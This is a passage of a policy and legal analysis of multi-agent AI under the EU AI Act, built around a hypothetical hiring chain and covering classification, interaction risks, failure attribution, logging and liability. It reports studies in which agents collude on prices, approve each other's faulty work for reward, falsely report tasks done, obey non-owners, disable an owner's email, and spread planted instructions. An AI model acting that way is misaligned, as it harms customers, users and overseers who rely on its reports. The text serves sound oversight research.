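The Commission limited the draft to classification and left provider roles to its planned guidelines on the value chain. The one-system rule therefore makes the hiring assistant high-risk but does not identify who owes the duties for it.

The draft can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the combination is the high-risk system, A is its provider because A sells it under its own name, and C is a supplier that must give A information. On the second, each part is itself a high-risk system, and C also owes the full set of duties for its agent.

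The European Commission's main passage supports the first reading because it classifies "the combined system". The later passage counts against that reading because under it the individual part "will still be classified as high-risk".

BSA fears the second reading and asks for a single, identifiable provider, which is the result Article 25 would produce. Software suppliers would benefit from this, but the argument is persuasive in the hiring example because the fault lay in how A combined the marks. Giving C a full set of duties would have added little, provided that C told A what "unconfirmed" meant.

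A drawback of the first reading is that, if C's agent stayed exempt, C would have no duty under the Act to make its register search accurate. A would then have to test the search or require accuracy in its contract with C.

The answer is less clear when nobody sells the combination. Suppose the employer subscribed to B's and C's agents separately and told a general office assistant to combine their results and reject the weakest candidates. The draft would probably treat all three as one high-risk system. The employer could then become the provider because it used a general-purpose tool for hiring. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also reads the Act this way.

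On that view, the employer would have to do the risk management and testing for a combination of three products it did not build. The office assistant's vendor might share that responsibility if its advertising had shown the product ranking job applicants, since hiring would then be one of the product's intended purposes under the draft. A regulator could have to question three vendors and an employer about one system. Classification would establish that the strict rules apply, but the four would still have to work out how to divide the duties.

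### Classifying agents by autonomy

Some researchers would classify agents by how independently they act as well as by their purpose. In a 2025 report for The Future Society, Nugteren, Oueslati and Staes-Polet argued that autonomous action, tool use and coordination between agents may justify an update to Annex III. The same year, Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo of the University of Bologna proposed a "Risk Jump", under which a highly autonomous system would automatically become high-risk, even if Annex III does not list its field of use.

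This could cover agents that the one-system rule misses. The applicant's personal agent, for example, might cross the threshold because it can make bookings on its own. Its provider would then have to consider how the agent behaves when other agents are slow or competing for the same thing. The provider still could not see the whole group of agents, but at least one company would have had a reason to test for the problem.

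Nugteren thinks the idea deserves serious consideration but would not treat autonomy as a single yes-or-no property. She separates an agent's initiative from the range and sensitivity of its tools. Initiative is whether the agent acts only when prompted or can start something long after the original instruction. Tools matter because searching the web is very different from having access to bank accounts or someone's messages.

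An agent with little initiative can do more damage than one with a lot. An agent that sorts a user's photographs every night has plenty of initiative but can do little damage, while a payment agent that acts only on command has almost no initiative but could empty an account by misunderstanding one command. A rule based on initiative alone would cover the photo agent but not the payment agent.

The main objection to classifying agents by autonomy is that it would cover harmless ones. The photo agent's developer would have the same duties as a company selling hiring software, and regulators would have many more products to supervise. Nugteren's second factor would exclude the photo agent, but it would still cover many ordinary personal assistants, which are useful because they can act unprompted and have access to a person's email, calendar and payments.

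Autonomy would also be a poor guide to the rejection in the hiring example. B's agent marked gaps, C's agent searched a register, and A's orchestrator counted to two. None of these tasks requires much initiative or any dangerous tool. Purpose is a much better guide to the risk here, so an autonomy test could supplement the existing list but not replace it.

An autonomy threshold would also create a new way to avoid the rules. Under the draft, the Commission does not let a provider take a system off the high-risk list merely by requiring human involvement. If autonomy triggered the classification, a provider might avoid it by adding an approval button, even if users clicked it without reading. Customers could also change a product's class by switching off the approval step.

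Article 7 gives the Commission less power than the Risk Jump proposal requires. The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight areas already listed there. A rule covering autonomous agents in every field would probably need an amendment from the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission might be able to add a more specific use by itself, such as agents that close customers' bank accounts on their own initiative, because essential private services are one of the eight areas.

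## Risks that arise between agents of different organisations

Once strict rules apply to a group of agents, somebody has to work out what could go wrong. Checking each agent separately is not enough, because some harm comes only from the way agents affect one another. The risk of such harm is an interaction risk. The applicant's rejection is an example, because it followed from two accurate marks.

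### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms of failure between agents, which differ in the agents' goals and in whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The applicant's rejection is also close to miscoordination, since A, B and C shared the goal of a good shortlist.

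In a conflict, the agents have different goals and reach an outcome in which at least one of them could have done better without leaving the others worse off. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Candidates' personal agents could do the same with interview slots, leaving some candidates with no interview while slots go unused. In a 2024 benchmark, Piatti and colleagues had language-model agents share resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases.

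Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually because the agents are supposed to compete. Suppose B and a rival screening firm each let an agent set its fee per CV. If each agent finds that the other immediately matches every price cut, both may keep their fees high, even if neither firm intends this, and employers will pay more.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

Automated trading provides a well-documented precedent. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume over that period was almost eight times that of the day before. In Nugteren's account, a single sell order set off reactions among many trading programs, none of which malfunctioned. Such reactions can form a feedback loop in which programs sell because the price is falling, their sales push it down further, and other programs respond to the new price.

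High-frequency trading programs probably did not start the Flash Crash but made it worse by exploiting brief imbalances in the market, according to later research that Hammond and colleagues cite. The crash is therefore good evidence that interacting programs can amplify a shock faster than people can respond, but weaker evidence that they can create one.

Reid and colleagues think similar loops could appear in ordinary markets as more people let agents shop for them. For example, if thousands of agents switch to the cheapest energy supplier on the same day, that supplier may raise its price, and the agents may then all move to the next supplier.

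### Experiments with language-model agents

Many recent experiments concern prices, because economists can calculate the competitive price and compare it with the prices the agents set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a common design from Fish and colleagues, in which two agents sell competing products over many rounds. Each agent sets a price, sees the results and carries its notes forward to the next round. The agents cannot message each other, yet their prices can settle above the competitive level.

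*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which high prices should be harder to sustain. The products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push the price down almost to cost. It did so in 25 of 28 pairings of conventional learning algorithms.

With language-model agents, the result depended on how the seller had set them up. Agents that saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every round kept prices high when competing with each other. Agents that received only a summary and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 rounds moved their prices towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine these settings as well as the model and its instructions.

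More sellers can make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two selling agents took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five never reached it within 1,000 rounds. The experiment had only ten runs for each market size, and every agent used the same fairly small model from early 2025, so five sellers may not be enough to protect customers from newer agents.

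Agents that can exchange messages have colluded more openly. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one simulation in which an agent kept trying higher prices and two others followed it. In another, the agents agreed from the start to fix prices.

Collusion can also be hard to stop. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to approve work only after seeing its complete log, but messages between the agents were too short to contain one, so the agents should always have rejected the work. But approval usually earned a reward, and many pairs began to approve each other's work anyway. Cahyono saved 45 of these pairs, 15 for each of three models, and tested ways to make them stop.

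Telling the agents that the reward had ended had little effect on two of the models, whose pairs still approved each other's work in 97% and 100% of the rounds that followed. For the third model, the figure was 56%. Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with one based on a different model. Where the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Repairing the channel so that agents could send complete logs worked much better. The agents then read the logs and rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono had planted.

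The agents in this experiment cut corners rather than set prices, and Cahyono's trials in two simulated markets gave no usable result. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that removing one offender is enough while the incentive and the underlying problem remain.

The evidence from real markets concerns software simpler than language-model agents. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found a 28% rise in margins where there were two competitors. Reid and colleagues, citing work by the same lead researcher, give roughly 36% for markets with two or three. Both increases are large, and the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. Collusion between language-model agents is therefore a credible risk outside the laboratory, although we cannot infer from these figures how common it will be.

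### When one organisation runs every agent

Reid and colleagues' three tiers of governance also differ in who can apply controls. In the first tier, one organisation can apply them all.

The typical failure in this tier is an error that one agent makes and the others accept. In mid-2025, the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, had four agents organise an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real.

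Reid and colleagues' main remedy for misunderstandings is to have agents exchange information in fixed fields instead of free text. An organisation can also compare the final result with the original task and test the whole system in a closed environment while introducing faults.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The agents in the AI Village also came from more than one company.

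If A had built all three hiring agents, it could have applied these controls without anyone's permission. It would lose some of that control once candidates sent their own agents to fill in its forms, because A's system would then include agents A does not govern.

### When several organisations agree on rules

The hiring chain belongs to the second tier. Organisations can negotiate the common rules among themselves or accept those of an intermediary, such as the operator of an online marketplace.

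Fixed fields alone would not have helped the applicant. B and C could both have put their marks in the correct field, and A's software could still have counted "marked" against her. Reid and colleagues warn that two organisations may use the same word with different meanings. Organisations can solve this by agreeing on what each term means and what the recipient may do with it.

The table gives some of the controls that Reid and colleagues describe for this tier.

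| What goes wrong | What each organisation can do | What a joint agreement or platform operator can add |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents understand the same term differently | Use fixed fields and have agents ask when something is unclear | Define the terms for everyone and test the agents together |
| Hidden instructions spread from agent to agent | Filter incoming text and give each agent few permissions | Limit agents to monitored channels and record where instructions came from |
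| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Very little, since those who hold back lose out to the rest | Set quotas or prices, and slow all agents down when use is too high |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Monitor its own agents' messages and reasoning | Compare prices across all sellers and suspend agents |
| Many agents react at once and prices swing | Very little | Delay transactions or pause trading |

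The marketplace operator matters most when an organisation cannot fix a problem alone or does not want to fix it. A seller whose agent colludes makes more money, so it has little reason to look for evidence of collusion. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces require sellers to monitor their agents and share the results. The operator can also see every seller's prices, which no single seller's records would show in full.

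This is a sensible place for the control, but operators are not ideal supervisors. Matching prices don't prove collusion, because prices can also rise together when every seller's costs go up. An operator that takes a percentage of each sale may also earn more when prices are high. If the operator suspends one agent and the seller replaces it, Cahyono's results suggest that the new agent might come to behave like the remaining ones.

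An operator that neither supplies nor uses the sellers' agents would probably have no duties for them under the AI Act, even though it could do more than any seller to prevent some of these failures. In the hiring chain, the closest equivalent to an operator is A, which does have a provider's duties.

### When agents meet on the open internet

The applicant's personal agent is in the third tier when it books an interview, because she has no agreement with the rail company or the other candidates.

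Mistakes in this tier are difficult to tell from attacks. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. Reid and colleagues also cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents. If one person can run many agents that appear to be independent, those agents can recommend one another, and a good reputation means very little.

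Attacks can also spread through a tool that many agents use. If someone tampers with a popular translation service, for example, its replies could carry hidden instructions to agents at dozens of companies that have no dealings with one another.

An organisation can protect itself by limiting what its agent may do, treating every outside message and tool result as untrusted, and capping the agent's spending and number of actions. Operators of tool directories can check new tools and withdraw dangerous ones. Reid and colleagues find that nobody can apply such controls across the whole internet. Common standards for identity and reputation cover only those who choose to adopt them, and no single operator can stop a failure that has spread across several platforms.

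Some problems, however, have simple local solutions. The employer's scheduling agent could have held one slot for the applicant for a day. She would then have kept her interview even if the rail company's agent had taken hours to reply, without the employer needing to know anything about that agent.

### What the EU rules require

Three parts of the EU rules are directly relevant to interaction risks. The first is Article 9 of the AI Act, which includes a duty to look for reasonably foreseeable risks. This duty covers the combined marks more easily through A than through B. Article 9 does not apply to the rail company's agent or to agents that set fees for CV screening, because their purposes are not on the high-risk list.

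Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse, after release, how their systems interact with others. A could examine a sample of rejected candidates each month to see which combinations of marks had led to rejection. It would probably notice fairly soon that some people were being rejected because of a career break and a company merger.

B and C would find this much harder. B knows it marked a gap and C knows it did not find a company, but neither knows what happened next. Nugteren points out that each provider analyses only the interactions its own system encounters, and that the Act has no mechanism for sharing the findings. A might discover the pattern and correct its own software without B or C learning that other customers could be making the same mistake. Establishing which agent caused a particular failure is also a problem.

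The third part is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which labs can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to Nugteren, it lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that labs must evaluate and calls for techniques to make groups of agents safer. These provisions concern models with systemic risk, so they would cover Lab L or Lab M only if its model is among the most capable.

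### Why testing one model is not enough

Testers assess a model's tendencies by presenting it with a situation and recording its response. When two agents interact, each response becomes part of the other agent's next input. After several rounds, they can reach a situation that no tester thought to include.

In the driving experiment, the danger arises only when a model that always pulls over to the right shares a road with one that pulls over to the left. An American driving test would reveal no fault in the first model, and the danger would be just as great if both models were perfectly reliable.

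Bichler and colleagues found that collusion depended on the set-up and the opponent as well as on the model, so it is not a fixed property of a model. In Cahyono's experiment, how often collusion returned depended heavily on which model the new agent used. Other researchers have found that two models can together produce insecure software that each rarely produces alone.

The code's tests are still worthwhile because they can reveal, for example, that a model readily offers to fix prices with a scripted competitor. A good result is much less informative, since it does not show that the model will behave well with a different partner or in another company's software.

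### The problem of too many partners

The obvious objection to a duty to test interactions is that no provider could finish testing them. Fifty agents can form 1,225 different pairs and 19,600 different groups of three, and test results may change whenever someone updates a model or rewrites its instructions. Providers might respond by letting their agents work only with a few approved partners, which would favour large companies that can supply every part themselves.

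This is a convincing argument against testing every combination, but Nugteren does not propose that. She would have providers test types of situation, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, and working with systems that have different objectives. For A's assistant, a short list would go a long way:

- two suppliers mark the same candidate for harmless reasons
- one supplier's reply arrives late or not at all
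- two suppliers contradict each other
- a supplier changes what one of its marks means

The first of these tests would probably have exposed the problem that led to the applicant's rejection. A would not have needed to test its assistant with every background-check agent on the market.

Providers can also share the work of testing. Reid and colleagues recommend common test environments in which several organisations run their agents together under realistic conditions. Where these do not exist, a provider can simulate other companies' agents, but the results then depend on its guesses about how those agents behave. Competitors may be reluctant to join tests that could reveal how their products work. An agreement or a marketplace's terms could make participation a condition of entry.

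For everything else, Nugteren would require providers to say what they have not tested. B could state in its instructions that it has never tested its marks together with another supplier's. Writing this takes almost no effort, and it would have given A a reason to run the test itself. But the disclosure should not release B from testing common uses of its own product, or providers could replace most of their testing with a long list of warnings.

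The reply to the objection is strongest when the agents in a group are known in advance, as in the hiring chain. It is weaker on the open internet, where conditions keep changing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests when it has a handful of competitors but faces dozens six months later. Tests before release cannot establish how such an agent will behave, so its provider would have to repeat them and rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

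### Where competition law fits better

The screening-fee example shows why Nugteren would leave some collusion to competition law. Even if the high-risk duties applied to agents that set fees, B could test its own agent thoroughly and still learn little about how it interacts with the rival's agent. The harm falls on employers across the market. A competition authority can compare all the firms' fees and demand records from each firm.

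Financial regulation is similarly a better fit for trading programs. Stock markets already have circuit breakers that pause trading for everyone after a sharp fall, something no provider could do by changing its own product.

Competition law may not cover agents that never communicate. Hammond and colleagues note that some forms of AI collusion may not be unlawful at present, and that it can be hard to say whether simple software intended anything. If neither B nor its rival told its agent to keep fees high and the agents exchanged no messages, an authority that had to prove an agreement would have very little evidence. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but they regard prices well above the competitive level as a serious concern for the authorities.

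An authority could instead examine how each firm set up its agent. In Bichler and colleagues' experiment, high prices persisted between agents that saw their rival's full price history and responded every round. If B had given its agent the full history, the authority could ask what legitimate purpose this served and whether a summary would have been enough. The law might have to change before the authority could order B to give its agent only a summary.

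## Tracing a failure to the agent and the party behind it

After a chain of agents causes harm, an investigator needs to know which step went wrong, which agent took it, and which person or company is responsible for that agent. Logs can help identify the step and the agent. Responsibility for the agent depends on the law, contracts and what each party had agreed to do, so even perfect logs may not establish who is responsible.

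Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, reviewed how other fields use the word "accountability" and found that assigning blame is only part of it. In a widely shared view, the accountable party gives information about its conduct, answers questions, defends itself and then faces a judgment. A log helps only with giving the information. Firm A would still have to explain why its software treated two requests for a human check as grounds for rejecting the applicant. The remedy could be to put her back on the shortlist, compensate her, penalise A or make A change its software.

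### How well software finds the faulty step

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and step that caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could do this. They collected 184 logs of failed attempts to answer real-world questions by 127 multi-agent systems.

They looked for the "decisive error" in each log. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contained several decisive errors, they chose the earliest.

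Three experts found the errors by hand, taking 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log identified the right agent most often, in 53.5% of cases, but found the right step less often than random guessing would have. Reading step by step was best for finding the right step, but was correct only 14.2% of the time. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

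Newer models do much better on the same collection, even without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several of them, including Anthropic's Opus 5, to find the error.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improves the method by having a model map which steps used the results of which earlier steps. The model marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what they affected, and judges which correction would have saved the task. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, another agent overlooked a film in it, and a later step gave the wrong total. The model used the map to trace the error to the agent that had overlooked the film, although the error only became obvious in the final answer.

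Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, trained a program to recognise faulty steps from a model's internal activity as it reads a log.

| Test | Length of logs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | Short and long | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 without a special method | Short | 67% | 51% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 without a special method | Long | 82% | 36% |
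| Deng and colleagues, best model | Short and long | 72% | 53% |
| Jin and colleagues | Short | – | 45% |
| Jin and colleagues | Long | – | 33% |

These results are not strictly comparable, because the researchers did not all test on the same logs. Judging from their percentages, Zheng and colleagues appear to have used only 28 long logs, so a single log would change their result by more than three percentage points. Deng and colleagues used all 184 logs, so their results are the best guide to current accuracy. Their method identifies the right agent in about seven out of ten cases and the right step in about half.

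Some tests produce much higher scores. Jin and colleagues' program found the right step in 91% of cases in another collection, but researchers had planted the errors in that collection, and the program had trained on part of it. Naturally occurring errors are probably harder to find.

A method that blames the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases should not be used to decide who pays compensation, but it can help an engineer choose where to look first. Even the 2025 methods were more useful for finding patterns than for judging single cases, since all three correctly identified which agent caused the most failures across the long logs. A could use such a method to review a month of rejections and have a person investigate any individual complaint.

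### Missing information and disagreement between experts

The difficulty comes partly from incomplete logs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that Zhang and colleagues' logs record the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from outputs alone.

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with much fuller records, including each agent's instructions, inputs and tool results and the design of the system. With all this information, an automated investigator found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the information about the system, it found the agent in 54% and the step in 17%. The figure for the step was raised to 33% by letting the investigator rerun the system from a suspected step to test whether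 a correction would help.

Nugteren argues from the 2025 results that providers cannot diagnose multi-agent failures alone, because if attribution is so difficult with full access to logs, it must be harder for a firm that has only some of them. The premise is now weaker, because those logs were incomplete and the methods have improved. The conclusion still seems right for C, whose log would record a search and an answer but not the rejection. Chen and colleagues withheld the same kinds of information about every agent and did not divide the records between firms, so their experiment cannot show how much less accurate attribution would be in a real chain.

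Better logs would not settle every case, because experts also disagree about what counts as the error. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled every step in 289 logs. They disagreed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Often they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code.

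In and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to assume each failure has a single cause. They recommend that software report several plausible causes and explain each one.

The rejected applicant's case supports them, because a change by A, B or C alone would have kept her under consideration. If the two marks and A's method of adding them up were all errors, then under the rule that the earliest error is to blame, B or C would be at fault, depending on which agent replied first. The order of replies would be a poor reason to hold either firm responsible, and since both marks were accurate, it is doubtful that they were errors.

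Chen and colleagues use a different rule, blaming a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. Under this rule, A's orchestrator would be to blame if A had told it to send open marks to a person. If A had given it no such task, the orchestrator did what A designed it to do, and the fault lies in A's design. An investigator would need A's specification as well as the log to tell which case applies.

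### What happened when agents dealt with people other than their owners

Responsibility for an agent is harder to assign when people other than its owner can give it instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks in a live but isolated environment. Four used an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, and two used Anthropic's closed Claude Opus. The agents had email accounts, chat, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

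Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or mistook an impostor for the owner. One agent passed an outsider's instructions on to another agent without anyone asking it to. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not.

In one case, an agent disabled its owner's email system at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the agent software or the lab that trained the model. They leave the question open. An agent cannot pay compensation, so in practice the choice is among the other four, and more than one could be at fault.

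The study was exploratory, and the researchers had given the agents very broad permissions. It therefore shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they do in ordinary use. It gives investigators good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own actions. If A's orchestrator reported "sent to recruiter for review", the investigator should check whether anything arrived in the recruiter's inbox.

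Agreement between agents can also mislead an investigator. In the same study, two agents correctly concluded that a message was fraudulent. But both had relied on the same account, which the sender claimed to have taken over, so their agreement added very little evidence.

### Identifiers, delegation records and shared logs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes technical systems outside the agents that would make the agents' actions easier to trace. One is identity binding, in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner.

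Each running copy of an agent would also have its own identifier, because two copies of the same product can have different users, tools and memories. The identifier could carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use, and could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Existing login tokens do not do this, since each works with only one service.

An identifier shows who was involved but not who asked whom to do what. For that, the firms also need records of delegation and logs that an investigator can join together. In the hiring chain, this could work as follows:

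1. A, B and C register their agents. Each agent receives an identifier that is hard to forge, and the register links it to the company responsible.
2. When an application arrives, A's orchestrator gives it a random case number and includes that number in its requests to B and C.
3. A records which agent made each request, on whose authority, for what purpose and with what limits. An agent that passes the work on adds the same details under the same case number.
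4. Each firm logs what its agent received, did and returned, with the time and the software version.
5. If the applicant complains, an investigator collects every entry with her case number and puts the entries in order.

None of this needs a major technical advance, but the firms have to agree on the format. Nugteren recommends that European standards bodies develop common identifiers, ways for agents to authenticate one another, and logging requirements that apply across providers. She recommends testing these in pilots before making them standards.

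The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. They consider it an open question whether current agents can support such standards.

Identifiers are only useful if other firms recognise them, and the reliability of a certificate depends on how well the issuer checks what it certifies. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

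### The cost to privacy and trade secrets

The applicant's log would contain her CV and possibly the reason for her career break. Combining three firms' logs would make it easier to trace the rejection but also to assemble a file on her. Chan and colleagues warn that weaker anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Thieves could steal identifiers, and attackers could use them to find valuable targets.

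Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities and reveal them only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. A random case number also helps, because it means nothing outside the chain. It would be better for the firms to keep their logs until the time for a complaint has passed, and restrict who can read them, than to delete them quickly, because the applicant might not suspect a problem until months later.

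Trade secrets are a harder problem because the most useful records are often the most sensitive. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 23% without the information about the system's design and settings. These records would also show how A's and B's products work. B might reasonably refuse to give its records to A, which could use them to build its own screening agent.

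Each firm could keep its logs private from the others and send the intermediary only a digital fingerprint of every entry, a short code that would expose any later change. An investigator bound by confidentiality could then read the full entries after a complaint. This would still cost money, and the firms would have to trust the investigator. Under Nugteren's sensible principle, the depth of logging and how long firms keep records should be proportionate to the risk. A hiring decision justifies detailed records, but an agent's question about train times usually does not.

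### Incident reports in the EU

The AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents, but to different authorities. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems report to national market surveillance authorities.

Suppose the applicant's rejection had involved both a flaw in Lab M's model and a poor design choice by A. If M's model has systemic risk, M would report the flaw to the AI Office, while A would report the design choice to a national authority. If the model does not, Article 55 would not require M to report anything.

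System providers' reports would also be incomplete. B's report, and C's if its agent is high-risk, could describe only a correct mark. Even if both reached the same authority, neither would show that A had added the marks together. Nugteren concludes that no authority receives a complete picture of how the agents interacted.

It is quite possible that nobody would report the rejection. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a firm would first need a reason to suspect, for example, unlawful discrimination, and B and C would probably have none. The high-risk rules for hiring also do not apply until December 2027.

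Nugteren proposes joint investigations for harm from interacting systems. The Commission and the AI Office would set out when providers must cooperate, what minimum information they must share, and what the AI Office does when an incident crosses borders. Voluntary pilots would explore how much to disclose afterwards.

Joint investigations would be expensive, so starting one for every unexplained rejection would make little sense. A national authority could begin by asking A for its log of the case and involve B and C only if their marks had affected the result. It could also open a joint investigation when many complaints describe the same pattern.

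Nugteren would also let users, researchers and civil society groups report suspected incidents, which the draft guidelines on Article 73 give them no way to do. People outside the firms can sometimes see patterns that no provider's logs would show. A carers' charity, for example, might hear from dozens of people whom different employers rejected after a career break.

An authority could receive many weak or mistaken reports, which is presumably why Nugteren would require them to be substantiated. The applicant would struggle to meet that requirement, since she knows only the employer's name and has never heard of B or C. It would help her that Nugteren also proposes requiring providers to disclose when several agents contributed to a result. If the employer also gave her the case number, she could make a useful report without working out what went wrong.

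### The records needed for the rejected applicant

| Party | Records it would need to keep | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Which CVs the assistant showed to staff, who was responsible for oversight, and any settings the employer changed | Whether a person could have seen her CV, and whether the employer had followed A's instructions |
| Firm A | The case number, both requests and replies, the scoring rule in force that day, the number of candidates left, any sub-agents, and A's specification for the orchestrator | Why the orchestrator dropped her, and whether A had intended this |
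| Firm B | The CV as its agent received it, the agent's instructions, the version of the fine-tuned model, the mark, and what B had told A about its meaning | Whether the mark was accurate, and whether A knew it called for a human check |
| Firm C | The company name it searched for, the register and date, the reply, the version of Lab M's model, and what C had told A about "unconfirmed" | Whether the search was correct, and whether A knew the limits of the result |
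| Lab L | The version and documentation of the model it published | Whether B had changed the behaviour in question, or it was already in L's model |
| Lab M | The model version in use and, for a limited time, C's requests and the model's replies | Whether C's record of the exchange is accurate |

With these records, an investigator could probably reconstruct the rejection in an afternoon. A's log would show that the orchestrator dropped her because of two marks, and the logs of B and C would show that both marks were accurate. The register of identifiers would link the orchestrator to A.

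The investigator would then have to decide whether A alone was at fault. The most useful records for this would be what the parties had told each other in writing, rather than logs of the agents' actions. If B and C had told A in writing that their marks called for a human check, the case against A would be strong. If they had told A nothing, they would probably share some of the blame. If A had instructed the employer to look at the rejected CVs, the employer would have to explain why nobody had done so.

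Lab L's logs could not help with any of this, because B ran its own copy of the model. If B had kept no record of its fine-tuning, an investigator might be unable to tell whether a fault in the screening agent came from L or from B. The applicant should not be disadvantaged by missing records, which is one argument for liability rules that do not require her to prove which agent erred.

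## Who pays when a chain of agents causes harm

Suppose an investigator has established exactly why the orchestrator dropped the applicant. To get compensation, the applicant still needs a legal claim against at least one of the firms, a loss that the law recognises and a defendant that can pay.

### Duties in advance and liability afterwards

The AI Act's duties apply before anyone suffers harm. A regulator can fine a firm for keeping no logs even if its product has never hurt anybody. A liability case starts when someone who has suffered a loss asks a court to make another party pay for it. A firm that followed every rule can still owe compensation for a defective product.

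Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through liability lawsuits rather than new rules. This approach is attractive because a firm that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them, and officials do not have to tell it how.

Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that liability alone can be counterproductive for the most advanced models. Society depends on the developers to discover the risks, but the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing what they find. Firm A has a similar incentive not to test how its suppliers' marks combine, because finding a problem would create evidence that a rejected candidate could use in court. A duty to run the test removes that choice, which is a good reason to have both the duty and liability.

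### The main grounds for liability

Negligence is the most general ground for a claim. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Foreseeability is the hardest of these to prove in a chain of agents, because B can argue that it had no idea how A would use its marks.

One reply is that courts could ask whether failures of a general type were foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure. In *Acting with AI*, a paper on US law, Yao (2026) accepts that this helps establish that a firm owed some care, but objects that it does not divide the blame among several parties.

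Under vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, employers also pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent is not an employee, so a court could apply the rule only by analogy. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, doubts that the analogy works for a chain of agents. The rule requires someone to have authorised the agent's actions, but an orchestrator may pass work to another company's agent that no person chose.

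Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the damage it causes even if the maker was careful. Srinivasan thinks this rule is also hard to apply to a chain of agents, because US rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas an orchestrator can choose them while it runs.

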